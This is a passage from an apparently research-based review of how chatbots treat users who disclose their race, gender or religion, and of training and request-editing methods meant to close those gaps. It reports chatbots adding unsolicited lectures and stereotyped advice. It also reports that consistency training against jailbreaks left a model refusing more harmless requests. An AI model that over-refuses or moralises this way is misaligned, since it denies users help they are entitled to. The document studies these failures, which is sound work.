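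Both methods could add the missing comparison between users who disclose an identity and users who don't. Wang and colleagues could add a 61st bin for conversations without any demographic keyword. Choi and colleagues could use the no-disclosure condition as their reference group, so that each constraint limits the difference between that group and one that discloses an identity.

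## Reinforcement learning for equal answers across race and gender

A developer can also keep the reward model and change how the chatbot learns from the model's scores. In October 2026, Demir and colleagues at Meta did this with pairs of requests that differ only in race or gender. They applied invariance training to a chatbot's open-ended answers, so their experiment is the most direct place to look for a penalty on users who disclose their identity.

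### Why ordinary training widened the differences

The team used a common form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each request, the chatbot writes a group of answers, 16 in this case, and the reward model scores them. Each answer's training reward is then

*z* = (*r* − *m*)/*s*,

where *r* is the answer's score, *m* is the group's average and *s* is the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive *z* more likely and answers with a negative *z* less likely. If four answers score 2, 4, 4 and 6, their *z* values are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Adding 10 points to all four scores would leave these values unchanged.

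A reward model therefore distorts GRPO only if it favours different answers for different users. To check this, Demir and colleagues had their starting model answer both versions of each request, then had the reward model score each answer under both versions. They used only answers with no race or gender words to swap, so each answer's text was the same both times.

| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
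| Average rise in score under the white or male version | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Rise for answers written for the white or male version | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Rise for answers written for the Black or female version | 0.153 | 0.088 |
| Bonus for an answer under its own version | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The white or male version got the higher score in 69% of the comparisons for race and 74% of those for gender. GRPO cancels the average rise of about 0.24. But the rise was larger for answers that the chatbot had originally written for white or male users, and half of that difference is the bonus in the last row. The bonus does affect GRPO because it means the reward model ranks answers somewhat differently under the two versions, so training rewards the chatbot for tailoring its answers to the user's race or gender.

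Kumar and colleagues found that reward models react to a self-description in an answer. Here the identity is in the request, where users would disclose their own.

During 1,000 steps of ordinary GRPO, the chatbot became more helpful, but its answers differed more by race and gender. This seems to contradict Eloundou and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning reduced biases linked to first names. The models' different starting points probably explain much of the disagreement. Demir and colleagues began with a model that they had fine-tuned on 10,000 conversations that mentioned no person, so it treated the groups almost identically and had little bias to reduce. Vijjini and colleagues tested some older open models at different stages and found that instruction tuning increased the spread in performance between identities, while preference tuning slightly reduced it. Training on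 human preferences can evidently increase or reduce these differences.

### Four training objectives

Demir and colleagues tried four ways of adding a comparison between the two versions of a request. Suppose *x* comes from a woman and *x*′ is the same request from a man.

Response Matching penalizes differences in the chatbot's wording. At each point in an answer, it measures the distance between the chatbot's next-token probabilities under *x* and *x*′, then adds a tenth of the average distance to the training loss. This also penalizes harmless differences, such as "her" in one answer and "his" in the other.

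Reward Symmetrization scores each answer under both requests. It needs a word-swapping rule, τ, which turns "She can call tomorrow" into "He can call tomorrow" and leaves phrases such as "White House" alone. An answer *y* to the woman's request then gets the score

½[ *r*(*x*, *y*) + *r*(*x*′, τ(*y*)) ].

An answer that does well only under its own request loses credit, but there is no separate penalty for a large difference between the two scores. In the paper's example, an answer that scores 10 and 2 averages 6, which beats an answer that scores 5 under both requests.

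Reward Expectation Matching compares the average score μ of the answers to *x* with the average score μ′ of the answers to *x*′, and minimizes

½(μ − μ′)².

Its weakness is that scores for answers to two different requests may not be on the same scale, so the averages can differ even if the answers are equally good.

Transformed Reward Expectation Matching avoids this problem by scoring both sets of answers under the same request. It minimizes

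½( E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − E[*r*(*x*, τ(*y*′))] )² + ½( E[*r*(*x*′, *y*′)] − E[*r*(*x*′, τ(*y*))] )²,

where E stands for an average, *y* for the answers written for the woman, and *y*′ for those written for the man. The first half compares her answers with his, after τ has rewritten his for a woman, and both under her request. The second half makes the same comparison under the man's request.

Here are invented average scores for three chatbots.

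| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's request, her answers | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Woman's request, his answers rewritten | 5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Man's request, his answers | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Man's request, her answers rewritten | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| **Loss, Reward Expectation Matching** | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Loss, transformed version** | 0 | 1.625 | 0 |

Chatbot A gives both users the same answers, but the reward model scores every answer one point higher under the man's request. Only the untransformed loss penalizes this harmless shift. Chatbot B tailors its answers, but both users' answers average 6, so the untransformed loss is zero. The transformed loss is ½ × 1.5² + ½ × 1² = 1.625. Chatbot C gives both users poor answers, and both losses are zero.

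Training applies this loss by adjusting the reward of each answer. Suppose chatbot B writes the woman an answer that scores 7 under her request but only 4 when rewritten for the man. Her other answers average 6 and 5, so this one is a point above average under her request and a point below under his. The two differences in the table, 1.5 and 1, set the weights. With the strength of the adjustment, α, at 0.1 as in the experiment, the answer's training reward changes by

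0.1 × ( −1.5 × 1 + 1 × (−1) ) = −0.25.

An answer that scores 6 under both requests gets 0.1 × (−1.5 × 0 + 1 × 1) = +0.1. The chatbot gradually shifts towards answers that serve either user.

All this relies on τ, which swaps words using a fixed list. It doesn't change names or subtler hints about identity, and it swaps every gendered word in an answer, including those about other people.

### The prompts and the tests

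The requests came from four public collections, including health questions from HealthBench and general ones from Anthropic's helpfulness data. A language model, Kimi K2.5, turned them into pairs by swapping the word for someone's race or gender, or by adding one if the request was about a person but mentioned neither. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked the pairs and labelled them under a policy the team had developed with domain experts.

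| Label | Pairs | What the two answers should be like | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | The same advice, depth and tone | Cooking instructions for a Black or white user |
| Dependent | 379 | Different, because a correct answer depends on race or gender | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either the same or different | Advice before a blind date |

Of the 2,582 pairs, 1,636 vary race (Black or white) and 946 vary gender (female or male). Another 725 prompts, such as "What is 5G?", aren't about a person and have no counterpart.

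Many of these pairs don't contain a disclosure. The paper prints answers to seven requests, and users describe themselves in only two of them. One user begins with "I'm a black person" and asks about saving money, and the other is a woman choosing a mortgage. The rest of the requests are about somebody else, such as a grandmother who needs health insurance or a ten-year-old at Disneyland. The overall results combine both kinds, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the method works for users who describe themselves.

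Demir and colleagues trained five versions of a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on the invariant pairs. One used ordinary GRPO, and the others each used one of the four objectives. They divided the data into four parts, then trained on three and tested on the fourth, rotating the test part.

Three of the tests restrict the model to a fixed set of answers. DiscrimEval measures whether a person's race or gender changes the odds that the model answers yes when asked to make a decision such as approving a loan. BBQ, which Choi and colleagues also used, tests for stereotypes. Difference Awareness includes some questions where equal treatment is right and others where it is wrong.

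For open-ended answers, three language models served as judges: Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, Qwen3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They rated each answer from 0 to 4 on four criteria:

- whether the advice would stay the same if the race or gender were swapped
- whether the answer assumes the same ability as it would for someone whose race or gender isn't stated
- whether the tone is neutral
- whether the answer avoids unsolicited comments on race or gender.

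The judges saw only one answer at a time and had to imagine the alternatives. Demir and colleagues averaged the four ratings, took the median across the three judges, and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 100.

On the starting model's answers to invariant pairs, all three judges gave the same rating 81% of the time, but about one time in seven their ratings differed by two points or more. Agreement beyond chance was only 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it reached no more than 0.39 on the other kinds of pairs. One reason for the low scores is that most ratings were near the top of the scale, where judges often agree by chance. Averaging over many answers removes much of the random noise, but it wouldn't correct a mistake all three judges tend to make.

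### What the training changed

Ordinary GRPO ended with the largest difference on DiscrimEval, the lowest accuracy on the Difference Awareness questions that call for equal treatment, and the lowest ratings on all four of the judges' criteria. The four objectives improved on these results with little loss of general helpfulness, since all five versions reached similar reward scores on prompts that don't mention a person. The judges gave the transformed version the highest overall rating.

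The fixed-answer tests did not reliably predict how models would do on open-ended answers. Response Matching did well on the tests but trailed far behind in the judges' ratings. Even ordinary GRPO looked less biased than the starting model on BBQ, although its written answers were worse on every criterion. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in two finished chatbots, which gave all groups equal access to answers but varied their tone depending on the identity in the prompt.

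The objectives slowed the growth of bias during training, but none restored the starting model's invariance. Reward Expectation Matching finished with a DiscrimEval difference far above the starting model's. Under the same request, the starting model's answers for one group scored almost the same as rewritten answers from the other group. After training with the transformed version, a group's own answers scored 0.41 to 0.97 points higher than the rewritten ones, a smaller gap than after ordinary GRPO. The starting model is a demanding standard, however, because it treated people alike, although its answers weren't very helpful.

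All of these versions used only invariant pairs in training, which could teach a chatbot to ignore race and gender even when they matter. In a second experiment with Reward Symmetrization and the transformed version, the team added dependent pairs and prompts that don't mention a person. They applied the matching objectives only to the invariant pairs.

With both objectives, the judges' ratings of answers to dependent pairs stayed close to those of the starting model, while under ordinary GRPO they fell. Ratings for agnostic pairs were also higher than under ordinary GRPO, whether the judges rated equal treatment or good use of the person's identity. On the fixed-answer tests, however, the transformed version correctly answered fewer of the questions that require different treatment, and the DiscrimEval difference grew as large as under ordinary GRPO.

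So the training didn't generally stop the chatbot from using race and gender in its written answers where they were relevant. The evidence comes from one small model and one reward model, and covers only two racial groups and two genders.

### Comments that users didn't ask for

The answers to the savings question show that a chatbot can fail two users in the same way. After Response Matching, the chatbot told the white user that "your race has no bearing on your ability to achieve long-term savings goals." It told the Black user, "your financial success is not determined by your race." Neither user had suggested otherwise. Both answers mentioned race again at the end, and the one to the white user called financial success "a personal journey, not a racial one."

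Someone who asked the same question without mentioning race would have no reason to get this lecture. If they didn't get it, the lecture would penalize both users for disclosing their race. Comparing the two users with each other would largely miss this penalty, because they got much the same treatment.

Such a comparison would also catch differences between the savings answers. The white user's answer covered employers' matching contributions to retirement accounts and paying off high-interest debt, and it cited a survey that supposedly found no racial disparity in savings rates. The Black user's answer left out both pieces of advice but included referrals to Black-led institutions and a claim that Black households have fewer assets than the national median. The judges gave this pair 58 out of 100, the average rating of the worse of its two answers.

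On the mortgage question, Reward Symmetrization harmed the woman's answer more than the man's. Afterward, the chatbot addressed the man as "a homebuyer" and explained fixed and variable rates. It gave the woman a similar explanation but added a section called "Considerations for women", which described fixed-rate mortgages as the safer choice because of women's lower incomes and career breaks. She had said nothing about her income or plans. Demir and colleagues suspect that this kind of commentary scores well under both versions of a request, so averaging the two scores doesn't discourage it.

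The transformed version's remaining failures were mostly unsolicited comments and disclaimers. Its answer to a question about the schooling of a typical female chef began by referring to "a female chef (or chef of any gender)". This disclaimer is a much smaller problem than a page of advice based on a stereotype. Its answer to a request for help choosing a Medicare plan for a Black grandmother gave practical steps, while the ordinary GRPO version's answer began with a statement that the task required "culturally competent, patient-centered support".

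### Can the training penalize disclosure?

The matching loss can be zero when both users get poor answers, as with chatbot C. Like invariance training in toxicity classifiers, it doesn't constrain how either group is treated compared with people who disclose nothing.

Reward Expectation Matching pushes down the scores of the group with the better answers and pushes up the other group's scores equally hard, so it has no direct effect on the two groups' average. On its own, it would therefore leave the disclosure gap about the same, although the average could still drift because the same neural network writes all the answers.

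But training also rewards helpful answers, and we can estimate which effect is stronger. Near a group's average, an answer that scores one point above it gains about 1/*s* from GRPO. For the group with the higher average, Reward Expectation Matching subtracts about α(μ − μ′). If *s* is 1, α is 0.1 and the group averages are one point apart, the net reward for a better answer is about 0.9 for the group with the higher average and 1.1 for the other, instead of 1 for both. The chatbot still learns to give both groups better answers, at slightly different speeds. With the same *s* and α, training would favour worse answers for the higher-scoring group only if its average were more than 10 points ahead.

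This makes the method unlikely to equalize the groups by making answers worse, at least at the strength that Demir and colleagues used. But the helpfulness reward protects only the qualities that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives high scores to answers that comment on a user's race, the chatbot can add such comments to everyone's answers without losing reward.

When the team strengthened the matching by doubling α to 0.2 in the transformed version, the DiscrimEval difference shrank, but so did the judges' ratings and the reward on prompts that don't mention a person. The lower reward suggests that users who disclose nothing could also get worse answers. Whether the disclosure gap grows would then depend on whether answers worsen more for users who disclose their identity or for those who don't.

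The experiment can't settle whether disclosure is penalized because it doesn't include the same prompts with the disclosure removed. The 725 prompts that don't mention a person are different requests, so their scores can't serve as a baseline for the savings or mortgage question. The closest evidence is the judges' criterion on assumed ability, which refers to someone whose race or gender isn't stated. In the mixed training, ratings on this criterion stayed near the maximum with every method. That is some evidence against a large penalty of this one kind, but the judges had to imagine the answer that such a person would have received.

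The missing requests would have been easy to include. Whenever Kimi K2.5 added a race or gender to a request, the original did not state one, so Demir and colleagues could have run these originals through the starting model and all five trained versions.

No published experiment appears to have measured a disclosure gap before and after invariance training of a chatbot. Audits such as *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), which tests whether explicit statements about users or their dialect trigger worse answers, examine models without changing their training. In *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024) trained medical models to bring their answers closer to those for questions without demographic details, but they measured bias as the largest difference between groups.

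In an earlier experiment with GRPO, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, 2025) trained a small Llama model on pairs of questions that differed in the user's stated gender, such as "I am a boy" and "I am a girl". They rewarded answers for high entropy, which measures how varied the symbols in a text are, and for similar entropy across the two versions of a question.

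| | Male | Female | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job questions, before | 4.56 | 4.62 | 4.59 |
| Job questions, after | 4.56 | 4.56 | 4.56 |
| Investment questions, before | 4.35 | 4.56 | 4.455 |
| Investment questions, after | 4.45 | 4.48 | 4.465 |

For job questions, the difference closed entirely because the women's score fell. For investment questions, the men's score rose and the women's fell. This is consistent with levelling down, but it doesn't establish that anyone got worse advice, because neither initial difference was statistically significant and a text can have varied symbols without being useful. Prabhune and colleagues also had no version of the questions without a gender, so disclosure gaps can't be calculated from the averages.

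A model can show no gap between groups because it gives every input the same answer. In *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, Nam and Demszky (2026) had models rate teaching from classroom transcripts on a scale from 1 to 7. In one 7-billion-parameter model, changing a statement about the teacher's experience from negative to positive raised the rating by 0.47 points on average. Two existing forms of preference training cut this effect to zero, but only because the model gave every transcript the same rating. Nam and Demszky's own form of preference training, combined with training on experts' ratings, reduced the effect to 0.04, and the model's ratings still distinguished better lessons from worse ones, though not very well.

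The training, which taught the models to ignore only experience, also didn't carry over reliably to identity. The difference between ratings of teachers described as white women and as Black men shrank in three of the four models but grew from 0.11 to 0.24 in the 7-billion-parameter model. The models were judging the work of these teachers, who were not users, so this is evidence about how invariance training can fail, not about disclosure.

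Vijjini and colleagues came closest to running the missing experiment, because they also tested models with no identity given. They tried two mitigations, neither of which was invariance training. In the first, they added random user identities to the instructions during preference tuning of a Mistral model. The spread in accuracy and safety between identities fell from 3.60 to 3.17, but tuning without identities lowered it to 3.27, so adding the identities made little difference.

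In the second, they instructed a Llama model to treat users alike. The most effective wording, which said that the model's reasoning and safety shouldn't depend on the user's identity, cut the spread from 3.53 to 1.84. But these instructions often lowered overall accuracy, so the model became more equal across identities while giving fewer correct answers to users who had disclosed one. This could widen the gap between them and users who disclosed nothing, though the gap could have stayed the same if the instruction also lowered accuracy for the latter group.

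## Answering as though the user had disclosed nothing

A chatbot trained to treat two identities equally may still treat both worse than someone who discloses nothing. A developer can prevent this by setting a different target: the answer the same user would have got without the disclosure. The tenant who writes "I'm Muslim. My landlord has kept my deposit" should then get the same advice as if they had mentioned only the deposit. If the chatbot meets this target for every identity, the group gap and the disclosure gap both disappear. The developer can either edit the request before it reaches the model or train the model to ignore the disclosure.

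### Editing the request

In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) add three steps around an existing model without changing the model itself.

1. A program picks out the identity terms in the request. A language model then judges whether removing each one would change the information needed for an answer. If it is unsure, it has to keep the term.
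2. A language model deletes the irrelevant terms, or replaces them with a neutral word such as "individual", and the chatbot answers the edited request.
3. Optionally, the chatbot adapts the style of that answer to the user. If a check finds that the meaning has changed, the user gets the unadapted answer.

In one example, a user mentions being a high school student and asks which European countries use the euro. The model receives only the question. The third step can then put the list of countries into simpler language.

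Deleting the whole statement leaves no trace that the user mentioned a group, whereas the marker used for blindness in toxicity classifiers does leave one. The model therefore receives the same text no matter which identity the user disclosed, or whether they disclosed one at all.

Zhang and colleagues put "I am [identity]" before each question, using 18 identities that cover education, religion, race, career, age and gender. Five of these, such as "PhD" and "unemployed", describe schooling or work, so they are closer to "I'm a teacher" than to "I'm Muslim". They used four tests.

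| Test | Number of questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 790 | Share of questions where the model picks the true answer over a plausible false one |
| MMLU-Pro | 2,500 | Share of hard exam questions answered correctly, with ten options each |
| AmbigQA | 5,000 | F1, for finding and answering every reading of an ambiguous question |
| Do-Not-Answer | 939 | Share of harmful requests refused |

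The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B, three open models well behind the current frontier. Before any mitigation, disclosing an identity lowered Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA, and its accuracy differed by up to 3.8% between identities.

The model apparently still had the right information. Zhang and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell true answers from false ones using Llama's internal activity. The probes were 86% to 87% accurate whichever identity the user had, and their accuracy varied less than a third as much as the accuracy of the model's answers. Part of this difference may arise because the probe figures are averages over ten parts of the model, which smooths out noise. But if the knowledge is intact, deleting the disclosure could plausibly bring back the better answer.

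### How much the answers varied

The researchers measured bias by how far each identity's score lay from the average over all identities:

PB = (1/*k*) Σ |*s*ᵢ − *s̄*|.

Here *s*ᵢ is the model's score when the user has identity *i*, *s̄* is the average of those scores, and *k* is the number of identities. They adapted this from Vijjini and colleagues, who use the standard deviation instead.

Each cell below gives the results in percentage points for Llama, gpt-oss and Qwen, in that order. The middle column shows the results with an instruction to answer without using or assuming any user identity.

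| Test | No mitigation | Instruction | Edited request |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.89 / 1.50 / 0.86 | 0.73 / 1.55 / 0.63 | 0.15 / 0.35 / 0.24 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.34 / 4.48 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.18 / 0.25 / 0.21 |
| AmbigQA | 0.40 / 0.65 / 0.47 | 0.34 / 0.47 / 0.56 | 0.11 / 0.17 / 0.13 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 0.76 / 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.86 / 1.48 / 1.33 | 0.42 / 0.55 / 0.55 |

Editing the request reduced the spread in all 12 cases, by a reported average of 66.3%. (A January preprint by Zhang and colleagues gave 77%, but it used a different safety test.) Scores on TruthfulQA and AmbigQA varied most between levels of education, and refusals varied most between the two career identities. So the largest differences came from statements that resemble neutral disclosures rather than statements about race or religion.

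The instruction didn't reliably reduce the spread. It greatly reduced gpt-oss's unusually large spread on MMLU-Pro, but on Do-Not-Answer it increased the spread for all three models, by 13%, 77% and 35%. (The paper's text gives the average increase as 11%, which doesn't match its table.) Asking Llama to revise its first answer to remove bias did even worse, raising the spread in refusals from 0.76 to 2.07. An instruction about identity may draw a model's attention to it, though the experiment didn't test that explanation. It's unclear whether these users became more or less likely to get a harmful answer, because PB doesn't record the direction of a difference.

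### Why a spread of zero can hide a large loss

PB has a more serious flaw. Suppose two models both score 80 when the user discloses nothing.

| | No disclosure | "I'm Muslim" | "I'm Christian" | "I'm Hindu" | PB | Disclosure gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80 | 76 | 80 | 84 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Model Q | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | −20 |

Model Q's score drops by 20 points whenever a user mentions a religion. Every identity's score is then 60, so the average is also 60 and every distance from it is zero. PB therefore rates Q as perfectly fair. It gives P a worse rating, although disclosure does not lower its users' scores on average. A uniform loss of any size leaves PB unchanged, because subtracting *c* from every *s*ᵢ also lowers *s̄* by *c*.

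The remedy is to measure from *n*, the score with no disclosure. With squared distances, as in the version by Vijjini and colleagues, the total splits exactly into two parts:

average of (*s*ᵢ − *n*)² = average of (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)² + (*s̄* − *n*)².

The first part on the right is the spread between identities, and the second is the square of the disclosure gap. The parts are 10.7 and 0 for model P, and 0 and 400 for model Q. A measure that includes only the first part misses all of Q's penalty.

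Zhang and colleagues therefore needed a separate comparison with the no-disclosure condition. They report these scores for Llama.

| Test | No disclosure | 18 identities, edited requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 80.3 | 80.5 | +0.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 50.1 | 49.1 | −1.0 |
| AmbigQA | 25.7 | 26.0 | +0.3 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 93.9 | 94.1 | +0.2 |

After editing, users who disclosed an identity did about as well as those who didn't, except for a small loss on MMLU-Pro. The experiments on invariance training lacked this comparison. But the table has no column for users whose disclosures were left in place, so it doesn't show how large a gap the editing closed.

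A further test on Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggests that the gap can be tiny. The model's average accuracy on TruthfulQA was 97.0% with the disclosures and 97.1% after editing. If the edited requests are treated as the no-disclosure condition, disclosure lowered the score by less than one question out of 790. The spread between identities still fell from 0.59 to 0.11 points, so this variation was almost the entire problem for this model.

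The clearest evidence of a penalty comes from three phrases that the team took from real conversations. They put each phrase before the TruthfulQA questions and measured how far Llama's score moved from its score with no disclosure. It moved 0.81 points for "I am interning at a company", 2.07 for "I was born in 1985" and 0.93 for "As a father". The paper doesn't report whether the scores rose or fell, but each question is worth 0.127 points, and only a drop fits a whole number of correct answers.

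| Phrase | No mitigation | Instruction | Edited request |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am interning at a company" | 628 | 641 | 634 |
| "I was born in 1985" | 618 | 634 | 635 |
| "As a father" | 627 | 632 | 633 |

With no disclosure, Llama answered 634 of the 790 questions correctly. All three phrases lowered that number, and editing restored it almost exactly. Mentioning an internship reveals no demographic group, yet it lowered the score nearly as much as mentioning being a father, so at least part of the drop seems to come from saying anything personal. However, Zhang and colleagues ran each test only once, and a difference of six or seven questions could easily be chance.

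With the instruction, the intern's score in the first row rose to seven questions above the no-disclosure level. The measure ignores direction, so this gain counts as slightly more biased than the original loss of six questions.

### Training a model to ignore the disclosure

Editing adds at least one extra call to a language model for every request. Training could build the same behaviour into the chatbot. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) starts from pairs of prompts, one clean and the other the same request with something irrelevant added. Some additions were hints that the user favoured a wrong answer, and others were jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to fulfil a harmful request. None were identities.

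In the simpler of their two methods, the model first answers the clean prompt. The developer saves this answer, *y*, and trains the model to minimize

−log π(*y* | prompt with the addition),

where π is the probability the model gives to *y*. The other method works on the model's internal activity. It trains the model so that its activity on the prompt with the addition stays close to the original model's activity on the clean one, measured over the text that the two prompts share at the end.

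For the tenant, *y* would be the answer to the deposit question asked without disclosing an identity. The developer would train the model to give the same answer after "I'm Muslim", "I'm Christian" and "I'm a teacher". Because each version of the question has the same target, the training ties the answers for every identity to the answer given with no disclosure, which the matching losses of Demir and colleagues don't do. Poulain and colleagues chose a similar target for their medical models.

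In tests by Irpan and colleagues, the simpler method cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one set of harmful requests. It also made the model substantially less willing to answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Method | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the answer | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Matching internal activity | 38.1% | 88.3% |

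The researchers point out that some settings gave a milder trade-off, and that developers normally add training data to prevent such refusals. They also warn that a model taught to ignore irrelevant information may learn to ignore too much. Similarly, a chatbot trained to ignore the religion that the tenant disclosed might also ignore the religion of someone asking about an asylum claim.

Nam and Demszky took the same approach with ratings of teachers. For each classroom transcript, the preferred response was the model's reasoning from the transcript alone, and the rejected one was its reasoning after it also read a statement about the teacher's experience. Preference training only has to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, which is how earlier versions could end up rating every lesson the same. Nam and Demszky added the training on experts' ratings to prevent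 this.

Their measure of bias has the same limitation as PB, because it compares a flattering statement with an unflattering one but doesn't compare either with making no statement. If both statements raised a teacher's rating by a full point, the measured bias would be zero.

Most of these statements describe the teacher being rated, but one test varied what users said about themselves. Users said they were either the teacher in the transcript, looking for feedback, or a coach evaluating someone else's lesson. The figures show how much higher the model rated the lesson when the user claimed to be the teacher.

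| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.06 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.62 |

The effect, measured on a scale from 1 to 7, shrank in one model and grew in the other three. Training a model to ignore one kind of statement can evidently make it more sensitive to another. A developer who trained a chatbot to ignore religion would need to check how it now treats users who mention their age or job.

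### When the no-disclosure answer is a poor target

Both approaches depend on the answer to the bare request being good. If a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for going to court when a user discloses nothing, giving every user that answer closes both gaps but leaves everyone with the wrong deadline. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make a model consistently unsafe, and they trained only on clean prompts to which the model already responded safely.

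In the teaching study, the ratings that the four small models gave without any statement about the teacher were a weak target. For instructional support, they correlated with the experts' ratings at only 0.10 to 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. Matching the models' ratings more closely would not have produced ratings of much use to a school, which is another reason the experts' ratings were necessary.

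Disclosure can also improve an answer. In experiments by Vijjini and colleagues, stating any identity lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on general-knowledge questions but raised GPT-4o's. Making GPT-4o answer as though users had disclosed nothing would have closed the gap by giving those who disclosed an identity less accurate answers. Vijjini and colleagues also found that several models gave safer answers when the user was a minor, because the models steered away from adult content. An editor that deletes "I'm 14" as irrelevant would remove that protection. The Do-Not-Answer test can't detect this harm, since a model should refuse the test's requests whatever the user's age.

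A factual question has the same correct answer for everybody, but a chatbot asked for recommendations by someone it knows nothing about has to guess what a typical person would want. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, in *Personalization Double Binds*, had 800 people put the same questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. ChatGPT offered both Italian and Mexican to 378 of the 387 participants who asked it for five cuisines, and offered Ethiopian to only four. A default like this suits some groups better than others, even when no one has disclosed anything. Zhang and colleagues leave opinions and recommendations out of their study because a good answer may depend on who is asking.

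### Removing too much or too little

Two members of Zhang's team checked 500 edited requests and approved all but six (98.8%). In one of the six, the editing program removed "woman" from "What does it mean when a woman person has short hair?", so the model answered about people in general instead of women. The word wasn't a disclosure about the user. Because the program looks for identity terms, not statements about the user, it can also damage requests from people who have said nothing about themselves.

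The editor made the opposite mistake with "I am a full-time worker. Have Americans been working more hours over time?" It kept the first sentence, probably because both sentences are about work.

The approval rate provides little evidence about harder cases. The team made the requests by combining the 18 identities with TruthfulQA questions, few of which have anything to do with the user. An editor that deleted every self-description, relevant or not, would also have passed most of the time. A better test would include many requests like the one from the job applicant who wears a hijab, where deleting the disclosure removes the legal point that matters.

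The editing can also miss identities that users reveal without stating them. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues found in *Stereotype or Personalization?* that chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations whether users stated their race or revealed it only through indirect cues. Deleting "I'm Black" still leaves cues such as a first name, a dialect or a mention of a historically Black college. Zhang and colleagues tested only explicit statements and left such cues to future research.

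Chatbots can also use information from outside the current message. In the study of personal accounts, ChatGPT gave a name for 24% of the participants who hadn't supplied one, though 15 of those 36 names were wrong. An editor that reads only the latest message would miss whatever the chatbot has stored. Incomplete editing could even create a new inequality, in which people who state their identity explicitly get the neutral answer but people who reveal it through their dialect don't.

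### Users who want the chatbot to know

Some people mention their identity because they want the chatbot to use it. The Muslim tenant might be hoping for the name of a Muslim legal charity. But the law on deposits is the same whatever the tenant's religion, so an editor could reasonably judge the disclosure irrelevant, and the tenant would never learn why the answer was so general. The optional third step wouldn't help, because it is allowed to change only the presentation. Zhang and colleagues tested that step on reading level, comparing answers for high school students with answers for people with PhDs.

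Wang and colleagues also surveyed 1,200 Black and white Americans about 60 possible requests. Black participants wanted answers tailored to their race for 16.7% of the requests, and white participants for 11.1%. Women wanted answers tailored to their gender for 23.0%, and men for 19.9%. Ignoring race and gender would therefore usually match what people want, but it would go against the wishes of Black people and women more often than those of white people and men.

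The same groups were also more worried about what would happen if the chatbot did use their identity. The table shows average worry on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Answers too generic | Answers based on stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Black participants | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| White participants | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Women | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Men | 5.3 | 3.6 |

The worry about stereotypes has some basis. When the researchers added "Keep in mind that I am Black" to a request for films, GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* every time, compared with 6% of the time for white users. Only one of 400 participants using their own ChatGPT accounts received that recommendation. Statements that researchers add to a prompt can thus produce much larger differences than ordinary use does, so the effects that Zhang and colleagues measured may also be larger than they would be in practice. But a user who writes "keep in mind"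 has asked for the identity to count, and deleting the sentence would disregard that request.

A chatbot could give the neutral answer, say which detail it had left out, and offer to use it. That would work better than a setting that users have to find. Wang and colleagues found that 68% of the ChatGPT users they asked did not know it had a memory where it stored facts about them, including more than half of those whose memory already contained something.

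## Race blindness after alignment and the criticism of erasure

A model that never mentions race may still encode racial stereotypes. People often avoid the subject in conversations, classrooms and job interviews so they won't seem biased, and psychologists have found that playing race down can itself produce subtle biases. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, looked for a parallel in Meta's Llama 3 models by comparing versions from before and after alignment, the part of post-training meant to make a model behave in line with human values. Both versions had the same pretraining, so any difference should come from post-training.

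### A word-association test

The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts based on tests that psychologists use on people. An explicit prompt asks how much the model agrees with a statement, for example that "black" is more related to "grenade" and "white" to "walkman". An implicit prompt asks the model to write "black" after one of those two words and "white" after the other. Other prompts contrast guilt with innocence, or unpleasant words with pleasant ones. The explicit and implicit prompts closely match in length and wording.

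The score is the share of responses that link "black" with the negative word. An unbiased model should reject nearly all the explicit statements and score about 0%. On the implicit prompts, it has to give the negative word to one side, so it should score about 50%. The results are for the model with 70 billion parameters.

| Prompts | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% |
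| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment removed most of the bias on one test and increased it on the other. However, the researchers recorded only the model's most likely response to each prompt, so the score measures how often the model leaned towards "black", not how strongly. A model with a 51% preference for the stereotyped pairing on every prompt would score 100%.

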